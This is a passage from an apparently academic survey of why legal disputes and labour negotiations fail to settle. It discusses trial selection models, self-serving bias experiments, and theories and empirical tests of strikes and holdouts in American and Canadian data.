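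The fifty-percent bias can fail when cases cluster. Suppose 45 of every 100 drivers were going at about 32 miles per hour and the other 55 at about 10, and errors again have a standard deviation of 5. Plaintiffs would win 45 percent of these disputes if all went to court. But disputes about drivers who were doing 10 settle, so almost every trial involves a driver who was doing 32, and plaintiffs win nearly all of them. Lee and Klerman prove that the bias cannot fail in this way in the original model if the distribution of disputes is symmetrical and has a regular single-peaked shape, as the normal distribution does.

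The claim that win rates reveal nothing is false when errors are large enough to matter. In the example with evenly spread speeds and errors of 10, plaintiffs win 40 percent of trials. If the limit fell from 30 to 25, they would win 50 percent, and an observer could see that the law had changed in their favour. With errors of 1, the win rate would be 50 percent under both limits. Priest and Klein thought real errors were tiny because only about 1 percent of American cases reached trial, which they took to mean that 99 percent settled. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. Gelbach nevertheless thinks Klerman and Lee are too optimistic about using win rates to detect changes in the law. The conditions under which this method works are hard to check, and assuming they hold comes close to assuming that selection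 is not a problem.

### Objections from models with an informed side

The main theoretical challenge to the 50 percent prediction came in the 1990s. Keith Hylton argued in 1993 that the side that knows more will generally win more of the trials. Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that, depending on the mix of cases, "any frequency of plaintiff victory at trial is possible".

Shavell's proof uses a screening model with two kinds of case. As in the earlier example, only defendants with the stronger case go to trial, so the plaintiffs' win rate at trial is their chance of beating those defendants. Suppose damages are 100, each side's trial costs are 10, and the plaintiff's chance of winning is 95 percent in three-quarters of cases and 80 percent in the rest. The plaintiff's best demand is 105, which brings in about 96 on average, compared with 90 from the highest demand that every defendant would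 accept. Plaintiffs then win 80 percent of trials. If the two chances are instead 50 and 15 percent, and equally common, the best demand is 60 and plaintiffs win 15 percent of trials.

Both examples still fit the more basic claim that trials are a biased sample. In the first example, plaintiffs would have won 91 percent of cases if all had gone to court. Klerman and Lee note that the examples also do not contradict the proof of the 50 percent limit, because the uninformed side in a screening model never becomes accurate.

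Gelbach shows why that defence fails. Suppose that in nearly every dispute, both sides are certain who will win and they agree. In a tiny fraction, each side is certain it will win, and in an equally tiny fraction, each is certain it will lose. Only the disputes in which both expect to win go to trial. Plaintiffs might be right in half of those or in a tenth, and the overall accuracy of forecasts does not determine which. Any win rate is therefore possible, even when both sides' forecasts are almost perfect and equally good, and the Landes–Posner–Gould condition determines which disputes go to trial. Priest and Klein get 50 percent because, in their model, neither side is more likely to be the one misled. If plaintiffs were usually the ones misled, they would lose most trials.

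### A reply with overlapping information

Bebchuk's assumption that the defendant is fully informed and the plaintiff uninformed is also an extreme case. In the traffic accident, both sides know something about the speed. Because they are estimating the same speed, a plaintiff with a high estimate should expect the driver's estimate to be high too. Klerman and colleagues keep these correlated estimates but add explicit bargaining, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and the other draws conclusions from it before accepting or rejecting it.

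Close cases still go to trial more often than extreme ones. Even a badly mistaken driver who was doing 50 knows that the case is lost. But the win rate moves away from 50 percent, in favour of whoever makes the offer. A plaintiff with weak evidence asks for a sum so low that every defendant pays it, so most cases that plaintiffs would lose never reach court. Very strong cases settle because the defendant gives in. The remaining trials come disproportionately from cases that the plaintiff is somewhat more likely to win than lose.

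Klerman and colleagues set each side's trial costs at a third of the damages. If courts never make mistakes, plaintiffs win 68 percent of trials. But a plaintiff with a hopeless case would then rather drop it than pay for a trial, so the threat to sue is not credible. If weak cases instead have a one-third chance of winning, which avoids this problem, plaintiffs win 78 to 80 percent. If strong cases also have a one-third chance of losing, plaintiffs win 55 to 59 percent. If the defendant makes the offer, defendants have the advantage instead. More accurate estimates move trials closer to the decision standard but do not return the win rate to 50 percent.

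The win rate does return to 50 percent if each side is equally likely to make the offer and the two are otherwise evenly matched. It can also return there if both sides submit sealed offers and bargain equally aggressively, but not if one of them is obstinate. In a later essay, Klerman and Lee count this work as support for the 50 percent limit. It better supports the idea that close cases go to trial, because that result holds under most of the changes in bargaining rules, while the win rate depends on which side has more bargaining power.

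### Different evidence or different readings of it

Daughety and Reinganum objected to divergent estimates, arguing that a rational litigant who learns of the other side's forecast should revise its own. Lee and Klerman answer that whether it should do so depends on why the forecasts differ, and that the Priest–Klein model allows two interpretations.

If the plaintiff and the driver start from the same general beliefs but have seen different evidence, the model is one of private information on both sides. Each would revise its estimate if it knew the other's honest one, but the plaintiff has a reason to exaggerate the speed and the driver to understate it. Lee and Klerman doubt that we can simply assume a procedure that would make both tell the truth.

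Alternatively, the two sides may start from different beliefs and know that they do. Exchanging documents would not prevent any trials then, because neither side has evidence the other lacks. Both interpretations lead to almost the same predictions about which cases go to trial, so win rates are a poor way to choose between them. An experiment can distinguish them better, because the experimenter can give both sides the same evidence.

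### Forecasts that differ on identical facts

George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues did this in a series of experiments in the 1990s. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes the design. Two students play the plaintiff and the defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same 27 pages of facts and testimony, and each knows the other has read them. A judge has already ruled on the same file, and the ruling applies if they don't settle. Before bargaining, each student privately predicts the award, with a reward for accuracy, and says what settlement would be fair. They then have 30 minutes to agree, and every five minutes of delay costs each of them $5,000 in legal fees. These sums count towards real payments or course grades.

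The students had no private evidence about the case, yet in the earlier experiments the plaintiffs' predictions averaged almost twice the defendants'. The experimenters call this a *self-serving bias*, a tendency to judge in one's own favour without meaning to. Pairs whose predictions were far apart were much more likely to end in impasse. The bias also appears outside bargaining. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same football game between their universities, and each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group did.

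Predictions and impasse might be linked only because stubborn people are also optimistic. A 1995 experiment with the same case tested this by varying when the students learned their roles. Some learned their role before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. Those who learned late made closer predictions, and fewer of them failed to settle. Because the timing was assigned at random, differences in character cannot easily explain the result. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias causes impasse and comes from selective evaluation of information. People who already know their side give more weight to the evidence that favours it.

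Warning people about the bias did not help. Students who had been told about it expected their opponents to be biased and thought that they themselves were immune. Babcock and colleagues therefore tried something more specific with 49 pairs of business students. In 23 of the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before making their predictions:

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed weaknesses |
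| --- | --- | --- |
| Settled within 30 minutes | 65% | 96% |
| Five-minute periods needed (impasse counts as seven) | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The exercise gave the students no new facts, but it changed how they weighed the ones they had and eliminated most of the impasses. However, the instructions told students that disputants often overlook their weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge, which may have hinted at how the experimenters hoped they would behave. The students were also new to litigation and had no lawyers or future cases to think about. Still, experience may not cure the bias. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of it among trial lawyers and people who negotiate teachers' contracts, and they doubt that litigants who do worse than expected in court will blame their own judgement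 rather than the judge.

The predictions may not fully explain the failure to settle. Among the ten pairs in this experiment who never settled, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by $41,800 on average. But a full half-hour of deadlock cost a pair about $50,000 or more in fees, so the average pair in this group still had a settlement range at the start, based on its own forecasts. The pair lost that range as the minutes passed, because fees already spent are no longer a reason to settle.

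Their ideas of fairness may explain why they let that happen. A plaintiff who thinks $50,000 is fair may refuse $35,000 even while expecting less from the judge. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people bargain in a laboratory where failing to agree started a strike that cost both sides money. Each side's view of a fair outcome was biased towards its own interests, and the larger the bias, the longer the strikes lasted.

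## The view that informed parties break down too

If hidden profits were the main cause of strikes, struggling firms could prevent many of them by showing unions their accounts. Once the least profitable firms did this, unions would infer that the remaining firms were doing better and would demand more from them, so the next least profitable firms would show their accounts too. Chun and colleagues use this argument to question whether unions' doubt about profits is large enough to explain real strikes. They accept that accounts would leave some doubt, but a union also hears from members throughout the firm and may know its finances fairly well.

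The private-information models also have trouble explaining delay. If a union could lower its demand every hour, a prosperous firm would refuse the first few demands and get a low wage within hours. In many screening models, the length of strikes therefore falls almost to zero as the time between offers shrinks, unless the union can commit to waiting. Signalling models avoid this by letting the firm choose how long to wait. But John Kennan and Robert Wilson showed in 1993 that these models need an implausibly high interest rate to produce strikes as long as real ones.

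### Strikes as accidents worth preventing

The joint-cost theory, proposed in 1980 by Melvin Reder and George Neumann and also by Kennan, concerns how much effort the two sides put into preventing strikes. Hutchens, Lipsky and Stern explain in *Unemployment Insurance and Strikes* (1992) that bargainers can agree on protocols, which are rules about how to negotiate, what to cover and when to bring in a mediator. For example, many American cities and their firefighters' unions follow the rule that firefighters get the same pay settlement as the police, so they have much less to fight about. But protocols are costly to negotiate, so the two sides write them only where a strike would cost more. Strikes should therefore be rarer and shorter where their total cost to the union and the firm is higher.

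How the two sides split that total should not matter. If a strike would cost the firm 90 and the workers 10, the firm can offer concessions in return for a protocol. It follows that if the employer pays for strikers' unemployment benefits in full through its taxes, the number of strikes should stay the same, because a strike costs the workers less and the employer more by the same amount. If other taxpayers pay part of the bill, strikes should increase.

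Hutchens and colleagues tested this on American states from 1960 to 1974, when employers usually paid only part of the cost of benefits. Some states gave benefits to strikers whose employer kept operating, or to workers laid off because of other people's strikes. In those states, a 1 percent higher maximum benefit went with about 0.5 percent more strikes. In the six states that had neither rule at any point in the period, the size of the benefit made no clear difference.

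Private information could explain the same result. In Card's example, if other taxpayers paid each striker 5, the payment would act like a higher outside wage and raise the share of negotiations that end in a strike from 15 to 25 percent. If the firm had to pay the 5 itself, it would accept a wage 5 higher to avoid a strike, the union would demand 5 more, and the share would stay at 15 percent. The joint-cost theory predicts how strikes vary with their cost, but it does not explain why talks fail when no protocol covers the dispute, so we cannot use it to determine whether better information would have prevented the failure.

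Other tests have given mixed results. Pantsios and Polachek (2017), in *How Asymmetrically Increasing Joint Strike Costs Need Not Lead to Fewer Strikes*, report that Reder and Neumann found some support in American manufacturing, while a later study of Canadian manufacturing found no significant relationship. Sopher (1990), in *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, found some support in a laboratory game with complete information. A bigger problem for the joint-cost theory is that most studies find more strikes in booms, when a strike should cost the two sides more because there are more sales to lose.

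Pantsios and Polachek argue that the theory fails because the split of costs does matter. In their model, each side misreads how much the other would give up to avoid a strike. Each side either concedes or holds out, and a strike happens only if both hold out. Suppose the union gains 10 if only the firm concedes, 8 if both concede, 6 if only the union concedes and nothing in a strike. If the firm holds out a quarter of the time, the union averages 7.5 whether it concedes or holds out. If the firm's payoffs mirror the union's, then in one equilibrium each side holds out a quarter of the time and one negotiation in sixteen ends in a strike.

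Raising one side's strike cost changes how often each side holds out. In one simulation, Pantsios and Polachek increase the union's strike cost from 0 to 3 on the model's scale. The union then holds out 26 percent of the time instead of 35. But the firm has more to gain from holding out, and does so 15 percent of the time instead of never. The probability of a strike rises from zero to 4 percent. When the union's cost reaches 20, the union nearly always concedes, and the probability of a strike falls to 1 percent.

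This is a reasonable objection to the joint-cost theory, but it does not show that informed parties strike. Pantsios and Polachek say that with perfect information the two sides would settle and there would be no game to play. The model's assumptions are also demanding, since the players must misread each other's willingness to concede yet know the resulting payoffs well enough to hold out exactly as often as the equilibrium requires.

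### Leaders who need their members to learn

In *Bargaining Theory, Trade Unions, and Industrial Strike Activity*, Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) saw little use in blaming strikes on miscalculation, because nobody could say when bargainers would miscalculate more. In their model, a strike lowers union members' expectations to what their leaders can win. If the leaders sign before that happens, the members may reject the contract or accuse them of selling out. The leaders therefore prefer a strike, even though it is against the members' interests.

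The smallest raise the members will accept after a strike of length S is

y(S) = y\* + (y₀ − y\*)e^(−τS)

Here y₀ is the raise members want when the old contract expires, y\* is the lowest raise they would accept however long the strike lasted, and τ is how fast their expectations fall. Suppose they start at 10 percent, would never go below 2 percent, and the gap between the raise they want and that minimum halves every four weeks. They will accept 6 percent after four weeks and 4 percent after eight. The firm knows this and waits until another week of lost profit would cost it more than the further fall in wages would save. Members whose expectations fall quickly are more likely to strike, because the firm gains more from each week of waiting.

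Ashenfelter and Johnson expected workers to demand more when jobs were plentiful. In American data from 1952 to 1967, a one-percentage-point fall in unemployment was associated with about 123 more strikes per quarter, when the average was about 980.

Ashenfelter and Johnson call the equation behind this schedule a "learning function", and if that is right, their explanation is partly about private information within the union. The leaders know what the firm will pay, but the members can't take their word for it, because leaders who had sold out would tell them the same thing. Showing the leaders more of the firm's accounts would change nothing, while convincing the members might make the strike unnecessary. But Ashenfelter and Johnson also mention lost income. The same equation would apply if members lowered their demands only because they were running out of money, and in that case better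 information would not help.

Leaders may also want something different from their members. In a model by Kyung nok Chun, union leaders care about the size of the union, and workers join only if it wins them enough to cover their dues. A firm may refuse a weak union even that much, so the leaders strike to preserve the union, even when workers can expect to lose more from the strike than they gain. The leaders and the firm may already understand each other perfectly. Information would help only if the members learned that the strike was a bad deal for them and could stop it. A similar conflict can arise between lawyers and their clients.

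### A reputation for toughness

Hicks's explanation that unions strike occasionally to keep their threat credible may also depend on private information, as a simple example suggests. Suppose a union and a firm will negotiate exactly five contracts, and the firm knows that the union would always lose more from a strike than it could win in that contract. In the fifth negotiation, the union has no later contracts to influence, so it will not strike and the firm offers little. A strike over the fourth contract cannot change this, so the union will not strike then either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first contract. If the firm is certain of the union's position, the union cannot build a reputation for being willing to strike.

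A little doubt about whether the other side is "tough" is enough to change this. In a model that Calabuig and Olcina published in 2000, a few unions are tough and strike unless the firm gives them almost everything. Ordinary unions have a reason to imitate them, because a firm that believes it faces a tough union gives in from then on. The firm can build a reputation in the same way. Even if tough types are very rare, these efforts to build a reputation can cause several strikes in a row at the start of a relationship, and more when the two sides care more about the future. Proof of each side's type would prevent all of these strikes, while information about the firm's profits would prevent none.

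Chun and colleagues are unsatisfied that a reputation in this model lasts forever once a side has earned it, because real strikes tend to recur, as in France. A reputation that faded as managers and union leaders left would fit this pattern better, but doubt would then return with each departure.

Theorists who favour the private-information explanation can therefore reply that many of these supposed alternatives still need someone to be unsure of something, often the other side's resolve. This also partly answers the argument about opening the books, because a firm can show its accounts but neither side can easily prove how long it would endure a strike. In "war of attrition" models, neither side knows what delay costs the other, and each holds out hoping the other will give up first. Chun and colleagues also describe a model in which both sides use a short trial strike to test each other's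 strength before deciding whether to settle or fight on.

### Fights with nothing left to learn

In Fernandez and Glazer's proof in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, neither side doubts the other's resolve. The union and the firm take turns proposing a wage, and after each refusal the union either strikes for that period or works at the old wage. Several patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves. In one, the union strikes whenever the firm refuses its offer, and it wins a high wage. In another, it never strikes and gets the old wage.

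These two patterns can support a third, in which both sides expect a month's strike followed by a wage between the old one and the high one. If the union goes back to work early, both sides start to expect the old wage, and if the firm tries to settle early, they start to expect the high wage. Neither side therefore gains by departing from the pattern alone, although both would gain by agreeing on the final wage today. A way to change their expectations together would help them, but more facts about costs or profits would not.

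Chun and colleagues think the strategies are hard to justify in the real world and that there are too many equilibria to predict much. It is also unclear why two sides who can talk to each other would stay in such a wasteful pattern. Pantsios and Polachek accept the proof but cite laboratory evidence, and field evidence from several countries, linking strikes to private information.

Chun and colleagues propose a more intuitive mechanism, in which a strike changes who has power in later negotiations. After American air traffic controllers went on strike illegally in 1981, President Reagan fired those who refused to return, and a wave of efforts to break other unions followed.

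In their simplified model, a union and a firm divide a sum R in each contract period. Before bargaining, both spend money preparing for a possible strike. The union might campaign among its members, and the firm might build up inventory. A strike costs each side C, and the union wins with probability λ. If the union wins, it takes all of R for that period and bargains again in the next. If it loses, it dissolves, and the firm keeps all of R from then on and no longer needs to prepare for strikes.

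Write e for the two sides' combined preparation costs per period and δ for the value today of 1 due next period. A strike costs the two sides 2C. With probability 1 − λ it also saves them e in every later period, which is worth δe/(1 − δ) today. They can keep the peace only if

2C ≥ (1 − λ) × δe/(1 − δ)

Suppose R is 100, a strike costs each side 10, preparations cost each side 2, and the union wins half of all strikes. The table shows the smallest part of the 100 that each side would accept in every period instead of striking:

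| Value today of 1 due next period | Expected saving from a strike that costs 20 | Union wants at least | Firm wants at least | Can they settle? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 8 | 14.7 | 81.3 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 18 | 8.9 | 90.7 | Yes, just |
| 0.95 | 38 | 5.6 | 96.1 | No |

In the last row, the two sides together want 101.7 out of every 100. The more the firm values the future, the more it would gain by getting rid of the union for good. In most repeated games, caring about the future makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other later. Here it makes cooperation harder, because a strike can change the game itself. In a fuller version of the model, this can happen even if the union survives, as long as losing today reduces a side's chances of winning later.

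Both sides know every number in this example, so telling them more about each other would change nothing. If they could promise to stop preparing for strikes, e would be zero and they could always settle. But neither side can easily monitor the other's preparations, so they are hard to limit by contract. Fearon's second explanation for war between rational states is a commitment problem of this kind.

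Whether such a strike counts as a breakdown depends on which agreements we compare it with. It leaves the two sides with more in total than any peace they can enforce, but with less than if they could enforce a limit on preparations. An inspector who could verify that the firm was not building up stocks might make such a limit enforceable. The two sides would need that information for as long as the agreement lasted, so exchanging facts before signing would not be enough.

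## What strike records show

The private-information models make predictions about strikes and wages that economists can check against records of past negotiations. Tracy published the first such test in 1986. Several more followed within a few years, mostly on large contracts in the United States and Canada.

### Uncertainty about a firm's profits

Tracy used share prices to estimate how uncertain unions were about firms' profits, assuming that if investors find a firm's profits hard to predict, its union usually does too. The data came from contract negotiations in American manufacturing between 1973 and 1977, each covering at least 1,000 workers.

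To isolate the uncertainty that the firm does not share, Tracy split each share's daily return into two parts:

return = a + b × market return + excess return

Here a is a constant, and b measures how strongly the share usually follows the market. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market rises 2 percent, we expect the share to rise 3 percent. If the share actually rises 5 percent, the excess return is 2 percent. The market part mostly reflects news about the whole economy, and the excess return mostly reflects news about the firm, some of which its managers probably knew first. Tracy measured both over 250 trading days ending six months before the contract expired, so that speculation about the coming negotiations would not distort them.

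When the overall volatility of a firm's shares was one standard deviation higher, a strike was nearly 3 percentage points more likely and lasted about eight days longer. Cramton and Tracy report that strikes in the sample lasted 50 days on average, and that the average over all negotiations, counting those without a strike as zero, was 7.5 days. About 15 percent of negotiations must therefore have involved a strike. The extra volatility raised that share by about a fifth, and the average over all negotiations by 2.5 days, or a third.

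A one-standard-deviation increase in the volatility of a firm's excess returns, which reflect news about the firm itself, raised the probability of a strike by 2.5 percentage points. This was more than twice the effect of market volatility, and only the volatility of excess returns was linked to longer strikes. Among firms in the same industry, the effect fell to 1.8 points, still larger than the market effect. These results support the private-information view better than a link with overall volatility would, because they separate news that managers may know early from market news that nobody knows in advance. The argument still assumes that managers knew some of the firm's news before investors did.

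*Testing Strategic Bargaining Models Using Stock Market Data* (Tracy, 1988) summarises mixed results from other measures of uncertainty. Sheena McConnell found more strikes in industries where producer prices varied more, but no significant link between strikes and the variance of forecast prices. Another researcher found more strikes at firms whose sales varied more. Tracy and a colleague later compared whole industries in Japan and found that disputes became more common with uncertainty about the economy and less common with uncertainty about the industry, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

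The American result also weakened when researchers added later years. *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) covers negotiations from 1970 to 1989 and counts holdouts as well as strikes. Up to 1981, a one-standard-deviation increase in the volatility of excess returns raised the probability of a dispute by 4 percentage points. From 1982, it lowered the probability by about 3 points. That decrease could be due to chance, but the difference between the two periods is harder to explain that way.

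Cramton and Tracy suggest that after 1981, American unions had more reason to fear that firms would permanently replace strikers. That could explain why a union would choose a holdout over a strike. It is less clear why the same fear would end the link between uncertainty and both kinds of dispute.

The same study found that uncertainty about inflation, which unions and firms largely share, did not make disputes more common in either period. This fits the theory that private information causes disputes. An earlier study had found more strikes when inflation forecasts were further apart, but when forecasts differ widely, unions and firms may also have different estimates of inflation.

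### What investors learned

In 1988, Tracy tested more directly whether bargaining reveals information. If investors know no more than the union, they should learn something each time the firm accepts or refuses an offer.

In one of Tracy's examples, the union and investors think a firm's profits before wages could be anything from 50 to 100. The union first demands 64, and the firm accepts if its profits are above about 89. Before the firm replies, investors expect it to keep 14.6 on average after wages and the cost of any strike. If it accepts, they learn that its profits are high and raise their estimate to 30.7. If it refuses, they lower their estimate to 10.2, and lower it again after each later refusal. The share price should therefore fall during a strike and rise when the two sides settle. Because investors learn about profits from the negotiations, the price should also vary less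 afterwards than before.

Share prices became significantly less volatile after negotiations, and they generally moved as predicted during and after strikes. But when a firm settled without a strike, its shares fell. This is a serious exception, because most negotiations end without a strike, and in the model an immediate settlement is good news about profits. Investors may have been responding to the wage itself. Settling the wage could also make a share price less volatile, even if nobody learned anything new about the firm's sales.

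### Wages after long strikes

McConnell (1987), in *Strikes, Wages and Private Information*, found the predicted concession schedule in about 3,000 American contracts from 1970 to 1981. After allowing for lasting differences between union-firm pairs, McConnell estimated that inflation-adjusted wages were 3 percent lower after a 100-day strike. Tracy reports that the decline was steepest outside manufacturing, at 7 percent.

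Card found no such relation in Canadian manufacturing. The data covered 2,258 contracts that 299 pairs of unions and firms signed between 1964 and 1985. About 22 percent of the negotiations involved a strike, and strikes lasted 54 days on average. Card examined how wages changed from one contract to the next within each pair, so that permanent differences in skill or location would not affect the comparison. Card also adjusted for unemployment, the industry's selling prices, wages under the previous contract and the year. Neither the occurrence of a strike nor its length had a systematic effect on wages, and the results were similar across periods and industries.

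Card warns against reading too much into this because his estimates generally cannot rule out the wage cut of about 1 percent that his model predicts.

Card's estimates are harder to reconcile with McConnell's steeper schedule. Card estimated that strikes of 45 to 89 days raised wages by 0.7 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. A strike of about 67 days, the midpoint of that range, should lower the wage by about 2 percent at the rate McConnell found. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

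Part of the gap may arise because Card looked only at manufacturing. Both studies could also be missing something that affects both strikes and wages. For example, workers who can easily find other jobs lose less by striking and will also hold out for higher pay. Strikes would then tend to accompany high wages, which could hide a real concession schedule. Card tried to correct for this by adding recent strike rates elsewhere and a record of wildcat strikes (strikes during an existing contract), but the estimates hardly changed. However, Cramton and Tracy report that later studies of Spanish and Canadian contracts rejected the assumption, made by both McConnell and Card, that unmeasured influences on wages were unrelated to strikes.

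There is also a theoretical reason why wages might not fall in longer strikes. If the union knows what its members could earn elsewhere and the firm does not, a union whose members have good alternatives can prove it by enduring a longer strike. Longer strikes would then end in higher wages. If both sides have private information, the two effects could cancel out.

Wages could also rise because the cost of a strike changes over time. Suppose a firm has enough stock to keep selling for the first 30 days of a strike. Its position is strong at first and weakens as the stock runs down, so a later settlement may bring a higher wage. Both sides should anticipate most of this. Cramton and Tracy calculate that, with a three-year contract and an interest rate of 10 percent, conditions after the first 30 days account for 97 percent of the weight in determining the wage, even if the parties settle on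 the first day. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* offers this mechanism as a possible explanation for Card's finding that wages do not fall as strikes lengthen.

These arguments reconcile the private-information view with Card's result, but they also make McConnell's result weaker evidence for it. If the view is compatible with wages that fall, rise or stay the same, a 3 percent fall is only modest evidence for it.

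### How quickly strikes end

Card calculated the settlement rate, the share of ongoing strikes that end each day, for 477 strikes. Over the first 140 days it averaged 1.8 percent a day, or about 12 percent a week. It was slightly higher in the first two weeks, at 2.4 percent a day, and rose briefly between days 45 and 50, but was otherwise fairly steady.

At a constant settlement rate of 1.8 percent a day, half of all strikes would end within about 38 days and 8 percent would last more than 140 days. In Card's data, 39 strikes (8 percent) lasted that long, and two lasted more than a year. Other researchers using broader sets of strikes have found settlement rates that fall or rise as strikes continue, so a constant rate does not hold in general.

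Kennan and Wilson compared screening, signalling and war-of-attrition models with American and Canadian strike records. They used several measures at once, which helps distinguish the models because more than one can match any single measure.

Suppose, in a simple version of attrition, that each day on strike costs each side 1, and each would gain 110 if the other gave in. Waiting another day is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side gives in that day is at least about 1/110, or 0.9 percent. If both sides give in at that rate, about 1.8 percent of ongoing strikes end each day, however long they have lasted. The average wage would not depend on the length of the strike either, because both sides remain equally likely to give in. This would fit both of Card's findings, a steady settlement rate and no concession schedule. In this example, each side is uncertain about when the other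 will give in, and showing the union the firm's accounts would not remove that uncertainty.

Signalling can also produce a steady settlement rate, but only with an extra assumption. In Cramton and Tracy's model, the rate rises within each dispute as it continues. To match the steady rate across many disputes, they assume that some unions are much less certain about profits than others. The more certain unions tend to settle early, so slower negotiations make up a growing share of the remaining disputes, which offsets the rise within each one. They combine 26 equal groups of firms, ranging from those whose profits are known exactly to those whose profits could be up to 25 percent above or below average. The result roughly fits the records. But because they chose the mixture to fit, the steady rate gives little reason to prefer signalling to attrition.

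### Why strikes increase in good times

The private-information models predict fewer strikes when the two sides have more to divide, and Tracy found some support for this. Strikes were nearly 2 percentage points less likely when employment in an industry was 5 percent above trend. They were also rarer in industries whose union workers had more experience, which Tracy treats as a sign that those workers were worth more to their firms than to other employers. But strikes were slightly more common in industries dominated by a few large firms, where higher profits should have made them rarer.

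In Tracy's model, workers who can earn more elsewhere should strike more often and, averaged over all negotiations, for longer. When local employment was 4 percent above trend, a strike was about 5 percentage points more likely, as predicted, but about two weeks shorter. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the average strike length over all negotiations did not clearly change.

A bigger problem is that Card found strikes became more common when an industry's selling prices rose. Wages rose too, which suggests that firms had more to share, and almost any theory in which bargainers consider the cost of a strike would then predict fewer strikes. Unions were also more likely to strike if inflation had left their members' real wages lower than expected at the end of the old contract. Card's model cannot explain this because it gives the old wage no role.

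### Counting holdouts

*Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) explains both findings with a model in which the union chooses between a strike and a holdout. During a holdout, workers earn the old wage but can pressure the firm by working to rule, which means doing only what the old contract requires. During one dispute, American Airlines pilots lowered their landing gear early and flew at low altitudes to waste fuel.

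The union chooses a strike over a holdout, in which its members keep working at the old wage, when the higher wage it expects to win outweighs the greater cost of striking. More disputes become strikes if inflation has eroded the old wage, because a holdout is then less attractive. The same happens if the firm's prospects improve while the old wage stays fixed, because the union has more to gain from a strike. Strikes can therefore increase in good times even if the total number of disputes does not.

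The records for 1970 to 1981 fit the prediction about old wages. A dispute was about 7 percentage points less likely to become a strike when real wages had grown by one standard deviation more under the old contract. The relation reversed after 1981. Cramton and Tracy suggest that falling real wages by then signaled that a firm was demanding concessions and might replace strikers, which would make striking riskier.

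Holdouts were far more common than strikes. In 5,002 large American negotiations from 1970 to 1989, 10 percent involved a strike and 47 percent a holdout without a strike. Lockouts, in which the employer keeps workers out, occurred in only 0.4 percent. Counting only strikes also gives the wrong impression of how disputes changed over time:

| Period | Strikes | Holdouts | All disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
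| 1970–79 | 13% | 39% | 52% |
| 1980–89 | 9% | 53% | 62% |
| 1980 alone | 8% | 35% | 43% |
| 1989 alone | 4% | 65% | 69% |

From the 1970s to the 1980s, the share of negotiations with a strike fell by almost a third, while the share with any dispute rose by about a fifth. Counting only strikes could therefore give the misleading impression that unions and firms had become better at reaching agreement.

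Not every holdout is a serious breakdown, however. Cramton and Tracy count a contract as a holdout if workers ratified it without a strike more than one day after the old one expired. If they counted only delays of at least six days, the share of holdouts would fall from 47 to 40 percent. Some of those delays may also have done little harm, because talks ran late while everyone worked normally.

Strikes lasted 43 days on average and holdouts 63, and every 100 negotiations produced about 430 days of strikes and nearly 3,000 days of holdouts. In a later paper, Cramton and Tracy assume that productivity falls by 25 percent during a strike, when replacement workers may keep the firm running, and by 4 percent during a holdout. A rough estimate on those assumptions is that holdouts destroyed slightly more value than strikes. If strikes stopped production completely, they would account for almost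 four-fifths of the loss. They chose the 4 percent figure to make their model match wage data and did not measure it, so the true division could be quite different.

Cramton and Tracy's model also predicts that disputes should last about equally long whether workers strike or hold out, even if a strike costs 100 times as much per day. Waiting costs the firm more during a strike, but waiting also gets it a proportionally larger wage cut, so the firm has the same reason to wait. The joint-cost theory would predict that strikes are much shorter than holdouts. In the records, the median strike lasted 27 days and the median holdout 32, which is close to Cramton and Tracy's prediction, though the gap between the means is larger.

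The model's match with the overall dispute rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model predicts disputes in slightly more than half of negotiations at almost any low level of uncertainty. If the firm's value for its workers can be up to 7 percent above or below average, for example, it predicts 52 percent, close to the actual 57 percent. The basic model cannot produce the 43 percent rate in utilities. Cramton and Tracy can lower the prediction by adding a fixed cost of starting a dispute. In their later survey, a cost of about 1 percent of what the two sides are bargaining over halves the predicted number of disputes.

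### What the records cannot separate

In the summary of a research grant, Kennan wrote that it remained to be seen whether the large body of bargaining theory had much empirical substance. He criticized the practice of studying each contract in isolation, since the same union and firm usually bargain again every few years. Card found that a wildcat strike during one contract made a strike over the next about 16 percentage points more likely, with no corresponding effect on wages. Lasting mistrust or a dispute about working conditions could produce that pattern even if the firm had no private information about its profits.

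Tracy's result also has more than one explanation. When a firm's prospects change quickly, its managers are more likely to know something the union does not, but the two sides are also more likely to interpret the same news differently. Either private information or divergent estimates could therefore explain why volatile firms have more strikes, and removing the market's movements from the share price does not separate the two explanations.

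Changes in the law can help establish causes because they alter the conditions of bargaining in some places and not in others. Three Canadian provinces banned firms from using replacement workers. One study that Cramton and Tracy describe found that strikes became 24 days longer and wages 4.4 percent higher after such bans. Another study, of Quebec's ban, found no significant effects. Because the bans changed what a strike cost each side but not what the union knew, these studies don't directly test whether private information causes strikes.

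A law that required firms in some provinces to show unions their accounts would be a better test. If hidden profits cause strikes, strikes should become less common there than in other provinces, especially at firms whose profits had been hard to judge. If the two sides interpret the same accounts differently, many strikes would still happen.

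## What court records show

Unlike strikes, trials end in a verdict, so court records show who won as well as who failed to settle. If one side usually has private information, it should win more often at trial than it would if every dispute were tried. The Priest–Klein model instead predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials when both sides forecast accurately and have equal stakes.

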